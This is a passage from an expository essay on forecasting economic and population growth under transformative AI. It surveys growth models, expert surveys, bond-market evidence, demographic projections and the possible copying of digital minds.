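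The ceiling would be higher if displaced workers could retrain, and retraining matters about as much as the automation does. If these workers could all move into the remaining tasks, each of those tasks would have ten times as much labour and total output would rise 100-fold, which is growth of 26% a year over 20 years or nearly 10% a year over 50.

Sigma matters even more. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for the case in which workers stay where they are:

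gain in output = (1 / (1 − share automated))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where the share automated is the fraction of all spending that goes to those tasks. For a share of 90%, a sigma of 0.3 gives a gain of only 2.7 times, 0.5 gives 10 and 0.75 gives 1,000. At 1 the gain is infinite, because the economy can then make up for any shortage with more of something else.

Jones and Tonetti set sigma at 0.3. At that value, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%, because software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by about 19%. Jones uses that figure in the published version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published the paper.

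### The dispute in 2026

Jones and Tonetti then modeled automation as it proceeds over time. They first estimated how much of past growth it explains. They found that productivity has risen at least three percentage points a year faster on tasks that machines perform than on tasks that people perform. If American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, by their estimate, 87% of the businesses' productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This estimate depends on knowing when machines took over each task. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find this out, a measurement they call "heroic".

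Their forecasts come from a model in which automation produces more ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

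Even in the slower case, growth could eventually become very fast. The model uses a single number for the strength of the loop between output, ideas and automation, and growth explodes if that number exceeds 1. Jones and Tonetti estimate 0.95 for the slower case, which implies that growth will eventually climb to 19% a year, although only after a very long time. With the same formula, 0.90 would give 9% and 0.99 would give 99%, and no one can measure the loop's strength precisely enough to tell these values apart. Waiting for data would not help much either, because in the slower case a future in which AI eventually automates everything looks the same for 75 years as one in which 3% of tasks always need people.

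Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth could be much faster. Their model has two feedback loops. Research sectors improve one another's tools, as when better chips help software researchers and better software helps chip designers, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and just 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

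The two papers give different dates, but in both, growth can explode, and whether it does depends on how quickly AI takes over the tasks that hold everything else back. Jones and Tonetti infer that speed from decades of past automation, and Davidson and colleagues infer it from recent progress in AI. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation sooner than Jones does, and mainly for that reason predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The online essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

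This is hard to settle from past data. The automation of farms and factories took decades, partly because each machine did only a few things and someone had to design the next one. An AI system that can learn most jobs might not need a new invention for each task. But Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that may resist automation for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom, and faster software research does not obviously help automate either.

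Bottlenecks also affect the risk side of the decision. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward. Almost all of an economy's links must improve before it becomes much richer, while an attacker can do harm by breaking just one. An AI that excels only at software might add little to output and still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. People would then face much of the risk before they received much of the growth, whereas in the simple version of Jones's model both arrive at the same time.

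### Low estimates and the full range

The lowest well-known estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 he calculated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade, as Jones and Tonetti report. He added up the cost savings on the limited share of tasks that AI can profitably take over in that time. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year. After ten years, productivity would be at most about 1% higher than without AI by Acemoglu's estimate, and about 7% higher by Aghion and Bunel's.

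Neither is an estimate of g_ai as Jones uses it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that low estimates are generally based only on the capabilities of recent models such as GPT-4, which dates from 2023. High estimates assume AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. Acemoglu could be right about the technology he studied, but that wouldn't tell us much about growth after transformative AI.

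Some researchers choose a growth rate by analogy instead. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) used two growth paths in a climate model, one based on the effect of earlier information technology and the other on an industrial revolution.

The table lists the published figures from lowest to highest, though some measure productivity or income per person and others measure total world output.

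| Source | Growth | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | under 0.1 points extra a year for a decade | AI cuts costs on a limited share of tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points extra a year for a decade | Acemoglu's approach with more favourable inputs |
| Ye and colleagues, lower path | 2.1% a year per person in 2100, against 1.8% without AI | AI resembles earlier information technology |
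| Jones and Tonetti, slower case | 2.5% a year by 2075 | machines improve at the pace typical of American business |
| Ye and colleagues, upper path | 4.1% a year per person in 2100 | AI resembles an industrial revolution |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster case | nearly 10% a year by 2040 | machines everywhere improve as they have in computing |
| Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu | 30% a year or more, possible by 2100 | AI can replace workers in both production and research |
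| Bayesian Investor | at least 30% a year by 2040 | automation arrives early and bottlenecks are weak |
| Hanson's 2001 model, as Erdil and Besiroglu describe it | about 40% a year | machines do most jobs, and growth follows the pace of computing |
| Davidson and colleagues | a singularity within six years | AI does all software research and 5% of other research |
| Roodman | infinite output, median date 2047 | the acceleration since 10,000 BC continues |
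| Hanson | doubling every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | the next jump is as large as earlier ones |

The estimates, from Jones and Tonetti's slower case down to Davidson and colleagues' simulation, differ mainly in how much work AI takes over and how soon. Evidence from late 2026 covers one part of that work, AI research. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. This is rapid progress towards the automated software research in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, and it makes Jones and Tonetti's slower case harder to defend for the AI industry. It is much weaker evidence about research in other fields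 or work outside research.

Having AI do more of the work has not always sped up research. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The following month, however, its chief said that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains. Bottlenecks would produce this kind of gap between automation and progress. With a sigma of 0.5, making 26% of research tasks free raises research output by only 35%. Output doubles when the share reaches 50% and rises tenfold at 90%, so a laboratory could automate most of its research before its progress sped up dramatically.

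## Estimating economic growth from experts and markets

The growth models don't establish how quickly AI will take over the tasks that hold back the rest of the economy. Economists who study how businesses adopt technology may have some idea, and investors stand to gain or lose money depending on the answer. Neither group has seen transformative AI, but researchers can at least measure what both groups expect.

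### What 560 people forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments), and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average to answer.

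Respondents forecast US GDP growth given their own beliefs about the future, and again assuming that AI would progress at a certain pace. In the "rapid" scenario, the fastest of three, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It completes years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenario specifies only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would use it. Because this scenario is close to the definition of transformative AI, growth forecasts that assume it are the survey's nearest equivalent to g_ai.

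The table gives the average probability for the rapid scenario and the median growth forecasts for 2045 to 2049. The typical respondent gave growth an 80% chance of being within the range in the last column.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth, all things considered | Growth if rapid | 80% range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
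| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

No group's median is close to explosive growth. The economists' 3.5% is below the 4.1% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. Growth at 3.5% would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their all-things-considered forecast. These figures are for total output, so growth per person would be lower if the population grew. Even with no population growth, using 3.5% in Jones's baseline case would lower the risk cutoff from 4.9% to about 2%.

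The economists' written reasons resemble the bottleneck arguments in the growth models. They expected businesses to take years to reorganise around AI, as businesses did with electricity and personal computers. They also expected power stations, chip supply and data centres to limit how fast AI could spread, and an ageing population and lower immigration to slow growth. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study it led, several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

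There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the medians. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the economists were from the group the researchers had classed as well known. The survey also showed respondents a chart of past growth, which the researchers concede may have pulled forecasts towards it. The economists' ranges are another reason for caution. Their 80% range for 2050 widens from 4.6 percentage points when they consider all possibilities to 6 points in the rapid scenario, a small increase for a world in which machines outperform people at most work.

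Some individual answers were also much more extreme than the medians. The range of 1% to 7% runs from the median of the economists' low estimates to the median of their high ones, so a few extreme forecasts barely affect it. One economist gave a low estimate of −100% growth for 2050 and a high estimate of 20%, using the −100% to represent at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. A superforecaster also entered −100%, citing a 40% chance of human extinction if artificial general intelligence arrives.

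Such answers make sense as forecasts of GDP, but they do not fit Jones's model, where g_ai is the growth rate if people survive and extinction enters separately. Setting g_ai to a forecast that already includes extinction would count that risk twice.

### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The widest gaps seem to fit this view, since they are between forecasters who have very different AI in mind. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's very low estimate with scenarios by Korinek in which GDP grows 18% a year. O'Neill and colleagues list a still higher forecast, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, of 30% or more by the end of the decade.

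Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about their own respondents. They took the total variance of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, and divided it into four parts:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
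| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects therefore accounts for roughly 50 times as much of the variance as disagreement about its capabilities. The pattern is the same for 2050. Most of the variance, however, comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what growth would be at a given level of AI capability.

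The 0.3% is small partly because these economists expect even very capable AI to have modest effects. Suppose two economists both think rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, but one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other 25%. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. If they thought it would add 28 points, the same disagreement would separate their forecasts by 5.6 points.

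A hypothetical example in the study shows how the result can reverse. One forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect growth of about 2% otherwise. Disagreement about AI's capabilities then makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about its effects only 3%. So Cunningham could be right about published forecasts, some of which assume that AI transforms the economy, and Karger and colleagues could be right about economists who mostly think it will not.

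Some of what looks like disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI. The "rapid" scenario sets a minimum level of capability but no maximum, so two economists who both assume it may picture different systems. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because respondents who departed from the scenario mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

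### How much the forecasts have aged

AI has advanced a great deal since the survey closed in February 2026. In the survey's slow scenario, AI in 2030 can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. AI agents often complete tasks of that length already, so the 39% chance that economists gave the slow scenario now looks too high, at least for software. The rapid scenario also requires robots that work in any home, and progress in software is much weaker evidence for such robots.

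A different group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, which is the closest thing to a second round. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study. But if rapid progress did occur, the panel's economists expected growth of 4.0% in 2050, not much more than the main study's 3.5%, and their forecast for 2030 was slightly lower than the main study's. The higher probability may reflect who answered as well as newer evidence.

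News about AI's capabilities can have only a limited effect on these forecasts. An economist who became certain of the rapid scenario, but kept the same view of its effects, would raise a 2.5% forecast to 3.5%. To forecast 10% or 30%, the economist would have to change their mind about bottlenecks. The more recent scenarios by Korinek and colleagues have no probabilities assigned to them, so they do not show whether expert opinion has changed.

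### Interest rates as a forecast

Unlike survey answers, bond prices depend on what investors do with their money. The useful price is the real interest rate (the return on lending after inflation), which in theory should rise if people expect either very fast growth or extinction.

Suppose that someone saves a little consumption for a year at a real interest rate r. The savings grow by a factor of e^r, but three things make them less valuable than the same consumption today. The saver discounts the future at rate ρ, has a yearly probability δ of dying in a general extinction, and will be richer by then, which makes extra consumption less useful. With utility curvature γ and growth g, these reduce the value by a factor of e^−(ρ + δ + γg). Saving and spending are equally attractive when the gain and the loss cancel:

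r = ρ + γg + δ.

People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of that wealth now, and people who expect human extinction soon see little point in saving. Both groups save less and borrow more, so lenders can charge higher interest rates. Rates can rise without anyone collecting a payment after the extinction, because the people who expect it change their behaviour beforehand.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in 2023 and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They found that long-term real interest rates had historically been higher when expected growth was higher. Since those rates were then low, they inferred that investors put little weight on either explosive growth or extinction from AI in the next few decades. Either transformative AI was further away than many AI researchers believed, or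 markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, anyone who recognized the error could profit by betting that rates would rise.

The level of interest rates is hard to interpret, though. With a discount rate of 1%, a gamma of 1 and ordinary growth of 2%, the formula gives a real rate of 3%, but governments have often paid less. Central banks, government borrowing and demand for safe assets also affect the actual rate. A long-term bond's yield also reflects average expected growth over the bond's whole life. If investors were certain that growth would jump to 10% for the last five years of a 30-year bond, the formula would raise its yield from 3% to only 4.3%.

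In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured how American bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds. In a standard model of asset prices, these falls mean that investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, assigned less probability to extreme outcomes such as extinction or an end to scarcity, or both.

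This is surprising if each release brought transformative AI closer, but investors may have expected the new models to be even better. Other economic news also arrives over several weeks, and two years include few major releases. The evidence ends before much of the recent progress in AI, so it is a poor guide to what investors believe now.

Even a perfectly accurate price could not separate growth from extinction risk, because the formula is one equation with at least two unknowns. With the same discount rate and a gamma of 1, a real rate of 8% would fit either 7% growth with no extinction risk or 2% growth with a 5% chance of extinction every year. In the simple version of Jones's model, a planner who believed that AI caused the growth and any extinction risk would leave it running in the first case and never switch it on in the second.

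Share prices are also an unreliable guide to expected economic growth. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but the higher interest rate that comes with it reduces what those profits are worth today. A company that makes AI chips can gain from a boom in data centres even if the rest of the economy doesn't grow faster.

### How well people forecast growth without AI

Long-run growth is difficult to predict even without a new technology that could transform the economy. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which implies growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. America's 2% trend would produce a roughly sevenfold rise, within his range. But he also expected people to work about 15 hours a week by then.

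Paul Samuelson's forecast was less accurate. The 1961 edition of his economics textbook suggested that the Soviet economy might overtake the American one between 1984 and 1997, but it never did, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Keynes and Samuelson both extrapolated from past growth, and Keynes did better because the causes of growth changed less in rich countries than in the Soviet Union. Transformative AI would change the causes of growth almost by definition.

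Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus tried to measure this uncertainty in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018) by combining a survey of experts with a statistical analysis of past growth. Their median forecast was that world GDP per person would grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100. The standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points, much more uncertainty than earlier forecasts had implied. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a two-in-three chance that growth will be between 1.0% and 3.2%. At the lower rate, people in 2100 would be 2.4 times as rich as in 2010, and at the higher rate they would be 17 times as rich.

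So a forecast of ordinary growth leaves a sevenfold range for incomes at the end of the century, and an estimate of g_ai should be at least that uncertain. The economists' range of 1% to 7% under rapid AI progress corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, roughly twice that of the forecast of ordinary growth. The true difference is probably smaller, because the economists' forecasts cover five years, and ordinary booms and recessions matter more over five years than over 90.

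Official forecasts look more precise than this. Karger and colleagues compared their results with nine forecasts of American growth from 2025 to 2029 by government agencies, banks and other organisations, and eight of the nine lie between 1.9% and 2.1%. But the forecasters may agree only because they start from the same trend, so their agreement is weak evidence of how far off they could all be. The superforecasters have a proven record, but mainly on geopolitical questions, and nobody has a comparable record of predicting growth 25 years ahead.

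### Whether the number would still mean anything

Statisticians measure growth by comparing what an economy produces in two periods, and they need prices to add different goods together. This works well when goods and prices change slowly, but when they change radically, the measured growth rate depends heavily on which prices statisticians use.

Suppose people buy ten haircuts and ten translations at $10 each, and spend $200. Over the next 40 years, AI cuts the price of a translation to one cent. People now buy 10,000 translations for $100 and the same ten haircuts for $100, so they still spend $200.

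At the old prices, the new purchases would have cost $100,100, so output has risen 500-fold. At the new prices, the old purchases would have cost $100.10, so output has doubled. US government statisticians compromise by multiplying two such results and taking the square root, though they compare adjacent years rather than the start and end of a long period.

| Method | Rise in output | Yearly growth over 40 years |
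|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 500-fold | 16.8% |
| Square root of the two results multiplied | 32-fold | 9.0% |
| New prices | 2-fold | 1.7% |

Every row covers the same haircuts and translations. The old prices overstate the gain, because few people would pay $10 for their ten-thousandth translation, while the new prices understate it, because they count even the most important translation as worth only a cent. Neither set of prices helps with a new good, since it had no old price.

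GDP also leaves out much of what people get for free. One economist in the survey pointed out that many uses of ChatGPT involve no payment, and that cheaper medical diagnoses could reduce the measured output of medicine. GDP can also overstate how much people benefit, because it includes investment. If machines spent decades building more machines, output could grow rapidly long before anyone consumed more.

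The economist Samuel Hammond took this criticism further in a reply to the reports on explosive growth by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu. He thought AI could speed up growth considerably for a time, but struggled to imagine 30% a year lasting. He also questioned what such a figure would measure. A planet made of diamond has no economic value if nobody can reach it, and if people could, diamonds would become as cheap as sand. In a virtual world, someone could own a thousand cars for the cost of the electricity. Measured production might collapse even though people had everything they wanted. Rich people might also spend more and more competing for status, which would raise GDP without making them better off as a group.

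Some survey respondents had similar doubts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who forecast especially high growth suggested that American GDP might stop being a relevant measure. They wondered whether GDP would include an economy in outer space, or whether the United States would still exist. The economist who gave 20% growth as a best case described it as "material utopia for all" and called such numbers "somewhat meaningless".

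These objections weaken forecasts of GDP more than they weaken Jones's model, which depends on how much better off people become. In principle, g_ai could stand for the growth in ordinary consumption that people would consider just as good as the new goods. If a virtual world were worth as much to someone as ten times their present income, it would count as a tenfold rise in consumption, even if it cost almost nothing. Hammond's argument that human senses limit how much anyone can enjoy is a reason for the model to use a gamma above 1, which puts a ceiling on the value of consumption.

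But no statistical office measures growth in this sense, and sometimes the comparison has no answer. A person might refuse to give up a cure for a fatal disease for any amount of today's goods, which would make the equivalent income infinite. Jones avoids part of this problem by counting longer lives through the death rate instead of consumption. For other new goods, someone still has to judge what they are worth, and the faster the economy changes, the fewer familiar goods remain for comparison.

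## Estimating population growth: births, deaths and digital minds

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a forecast that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They assumed that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, get better at surviving as their numbers rise, because they can communicate and work together. A larger population would then grow faster, instead of slowing down as it ran out of space. The curve that best fitted the estimates was

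N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost exactly 1, the population doubles each time half of the remaining years have passed. The formula gives 2.8 billion people in 1960, 5.5 billion in 1993, 11 billion in 2010 and 21 billion in 2018. A year before the end, it gives 179 billion.

The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years. Roodman later fitted the same underlying equation to world output, with B at 0.55 instead of about 1.01. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and used the equation to get people's attention. The three researchers wanted the world to cut its birth rate by about half.

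On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.33 billion people, according to United Nations figures compiled by Statistics Times, and the population was growing by 0.83% a year. Growth had peaked at 2.28% in 1963, only three years after the forecast. The total population took much longer to fall behind, because growth of 2.28% was well above the 1.6% that the formula gives for 1963, which at first put the population ahead of the curve. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast date, while SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says it fell behind from around 1993. Anyone who checked the forecast against the total would therefore have found little wrong with it for 30 years after growth began to slow.

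Von Foerster and his colleagues had mistaken the cause of the growth. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the economic demographer Dean Spears explains that the population boomed because more children survived, not because families had more of them. Death rates can only fall so far, and parents whose children survive tend to have fewer. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told the magazine that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, so the cut the researchers wanted has happened.

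Estimating births and deaths separately works better than fitting a curve to the total population, because births and deaths each have their own limits, which the curve could not show. If digital minds count as people, copying is a third factor in population growth.

### What an end to death would add

If AI prevented all of the 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people that INED gives for 2026, and the birth rate stayed the same, population growth would rise by 0.77 percentage points, to 1.6% a year. The population would double in 44 years instead of 84. This is the most that medicine could add to today's rate by preventing deaths. The real gain would be slightly smaller, since some people would still die in accidents. Even the life expectancy of 1,400 years that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses in a rival model implies a death rate of about 0.07% a year.

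The possible gain will grow as the world ages, since today's death rate is low because so many people are young. In a population with constant size and age structure, the death rate equals 1 divided by life expectancy. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects a life expectancy of 77.4 years in 2054, which would give such a population a death rate of 1.3%. Ending death could therefore add somewhat more than one percentage point to annual population growth, compared with an older world that never adopted AI.

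But growth of 1.6% would not last. About 133 million people are born each year. If that number stayed constant and nobody died, the population would reach 21.6 billion after a century but would then be growing by only 0.6% a year. If women instead had 1.4 children on average, each generation would be about 30% smaller than the one before, so even if nobody died, all the generations together would never exceed about 3.3 times the size of the first.

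If people stopped dying, the population would become much larger, but it would keep growing at the constant rate that Jones's formula assumes only if there were enough births.

### How far demographers can see

The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. That is average growth of just under 0.3% a year from today's 8.3 billion, so the current rate of 0.83% is too high as a forecast for the century. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. *Reproductive Rights and Global Population Projections*, a comparison by the campaign group Population Matters, includes two lower projections. The research institute IIASA projects a peak of 10.13 billion in 2080. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington projects a peak of 9.7 billion in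 2064 and a fall to 8.8 billion by 2100, which would mean average growth of less than 0.1% a year between now and then. The average growth rates implied by the projections for 2100 therefore differ by only about 0.2 percentage points a year.

Past projections of world population have been good. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) found that most UN projections since 1968 came within 1% to 2% of later estimates, and none missed by more than 5%. Projections from the 1950s were often wrong by more than 10%. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) put the error in a 40-year-old world projection at 4%, or 0.1 percentage points in the annual growth rate. The uncertainty about economic growth in the 2018 study by Christensen and colleagues was about ten times as large as that 0.1-point error.

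Some of this accuracy is luck, because errors in one region cancelled errors in another. In Europe, for example, the UN tended to expect too many children and too few old people. Much of the rest arises because most of the people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born. The UN attributes 79% of the growth it expects by 2054 to the youth of today's population, which will produce many parents even if each has few children.

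Longer-term forecasts depend on how many children future generations will want, and demographers are much less certain about that. In 2013 the UN put the chance that world population would peak this century at 30%, and it now puts it at 80%. The record also comes from a period when no technology suddenly changed how long people live or how they have children, so it is weak evidence about a world in which AI has done both.

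### How many children people might have

The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, have some of the fastest natural growth on record. In 1874, 443 of them settled in communal colonies in what is now South Dakota. By 1990 there were 31,521, an average increase of 3.7% a year with almost no recruits. Women had more than ten children each until the middle of the 20th century, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*. Among countries, Kenya had a similar rate in 1979, when births exceeded deaths by about 4% of the population, according to the data website Blue Marble Citizen. Census records in much of Africa were poor at the time, so that number is approximate.

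About 4% a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of the record rate of natural growth. Better medicine could not have raised it much, because even the Hutterites, who had 45.9 births per 1,000 people in 1950, would have grown by only 4.6% a year if none had died. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* takes their average of about ten children per family as an example of the theoretical maximum for humans, although other demographers think even the Hutterites limited their births somewhat.

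Such records are a poor guide to what most people will do. Hutterite women were having only 4.8 children each by 1990. Extrapolations of population growth and decline can both make poor forecasts. If the Hutterites kept growing at their average rate since 1874, they alone would outnumber today's world population by about 2330. The demographers David Swanson and Jeff Tayman used the fall in fertility between 2019 and 2024 to forecast human extinction by 2339, as New Scientist's *Feedback* (2025) reported.

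Long-run growth depends on how many children people have and how old they are when they have them. If nearly everyone survives to adulthood, the yearly growth rate settles at

(children per couple / 2)^(1 / generation length) − 1,

where the generation length is the average age of parents when their children are born.

| Children per couple | Parents aged 30 on average | Parents aged 60 on average |
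|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.3% | −1.1% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 2.7% |

AI might increase births by making people richer, freeing parents from the need to work, and doing much of the housework and childcare. But so far, fertility has fallen as countries have become richer. The United Nations estimates that the world average fell from 3.31 births per woman in 1990 to 2.25 in 2024, and more than half of all countries are below the 2.1 needed to keep a population constant. For 24 countries with very low fertility and populations already past their peak, the UN puts the chance of a return to 2.1 within 30 years at 0.1%. Spears describes low and falling birth rates as a trend that is at least several decades old and found almost everywhere. AI could strengthen this trend if artificial companions and entertainment compete with family life.

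The historical evidence suggests that fertility will stay low, but all of it comes from societies where children took up much of their parents' time. Nobody knows how many children people would want if raising them no longer took up that time.

Treatments that let women have children at 50 or 70 would help those who had waited too long. By the late 2030s, half the women in countries whose populations have peaked will be too old to conceive naturally. But if couples have three children at 60 instead of 30, the population grows at half the rate, as the table shows. Longer fertility therefore speeds up growth only if people use the extra years to have enough extra children.

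Artificial wombs would remove the limits of pregnancy, but on their own they might not change much, since raising a child takes far longer than carrying one. Combined with machines that could raise children, they would let a government or a rich individual create as many people as it could pay for. With 20 children for every two adults and a new generation every 25 years, the population would grow by 9.6% a year. There is no demographic evidence on whether anyone would do this. For biological humans, any growth rate much above 5% is a value that a modeller chooses in order to see what would follow.

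### Minds that people can copy

A digital mind needs no childhood. Once one exists, its owner can run a second copy on any suitable computer, and the copy has all the abilities of the original. The number of minds is then

computing power devoted to minds / computing power needed per mind.

If the available hardware doubles every two years, the number of digital minds can grow by 41% a year. If better software also halves the computing power each mind needs every two years, their number can double every year. The growth of hardware and software limits how fast the population can grow, because copying a file takes so little time.

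Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that as long as a digital mind earns enough to pay for new hardware, its owners can keep adding copies, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the economics of a society of emulated human brains. Employers copy the most productive workers for as long as a copy earns more than its computer and electricity cost, and competition between the copies pushes wages down to about that cost. Hanson guesses that such an economy might double every month or so, and its population would grow about as fast. Doubling every month for a year would multiply the population by 4,096.

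The most direct evidence of what experts expect comes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 people. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity to be benefited or harmed. The median respondent gave a 73% chance that people will ever create such a mind, 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first one would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans.

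The median answers were one year for 1,000 humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. The averages were far longer, even though they exclude everyone who answered "never". The table converts both sets of answers into growth rates.

| Increase in welfare capacity | Growth by the median answers | Growth by the average answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 million humans | 1,000-fold in a year | 41% a year for 20 years |
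| 1 million to 1 billion | 900% a year for 3 years | 13% a year for 56 years |
| 1 billion to 1 trillion | 298% a year for 5 years | 1.7% a year for 408 years |

A few respondents who expected growth to take centuries or millennia account for most of the difference. The survey therefore suggests that respondents typically expected rapid growth, but it gives no single usable rate. One respondent called their answer to this question the most speculative they had given. Caviola and Saad also warn that the sample probably has too many people who think digital minds likely or important, because they recruited many respondents through networks of people who study such minds.

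Respondents expected rapid growth partly because training a model takes much more computing power than running one copy of it, so the developer of the first digital mind could use the hardware that trained it to run thousands or millions. One calculation in the survey assumes that a mind needs 10^15 operations a second, about as much as a human brain by one common estimate. A trillion minds would then need 10^27 operations a second, and the calculation suggests that this much computing power might exist by the time the first digital mind is created.

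The survey also cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used to train AI systems grows 4.6-fold a year and the efficiency of the software grows threefold. Multiplied together, these would allow the number of minds to grow about 14-fold a year. That rate is probably too high for the world as a whole, because a company can train a larger model by moving existing chips from other work, which doesn't increase the world's total computing power.

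People might also decide not to make the copies. There may be little demand for minds with human-like feelings if simpler software does the same work. Governments could ban or limit copying. In one scenario in the survey, people create a million digital minds without realising it, then stop once they understand what they have done.

Energy would also limit rapid growth. If a million digital minds each used 20 watts, as a human brain does, and their number grew by 40% a year, after 68 years they would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. More efficient computers or settlements in space would postpone this limit, but not for long at this rate. A high n_ai is therefore plausible only temporarily.

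### Whether the copies count

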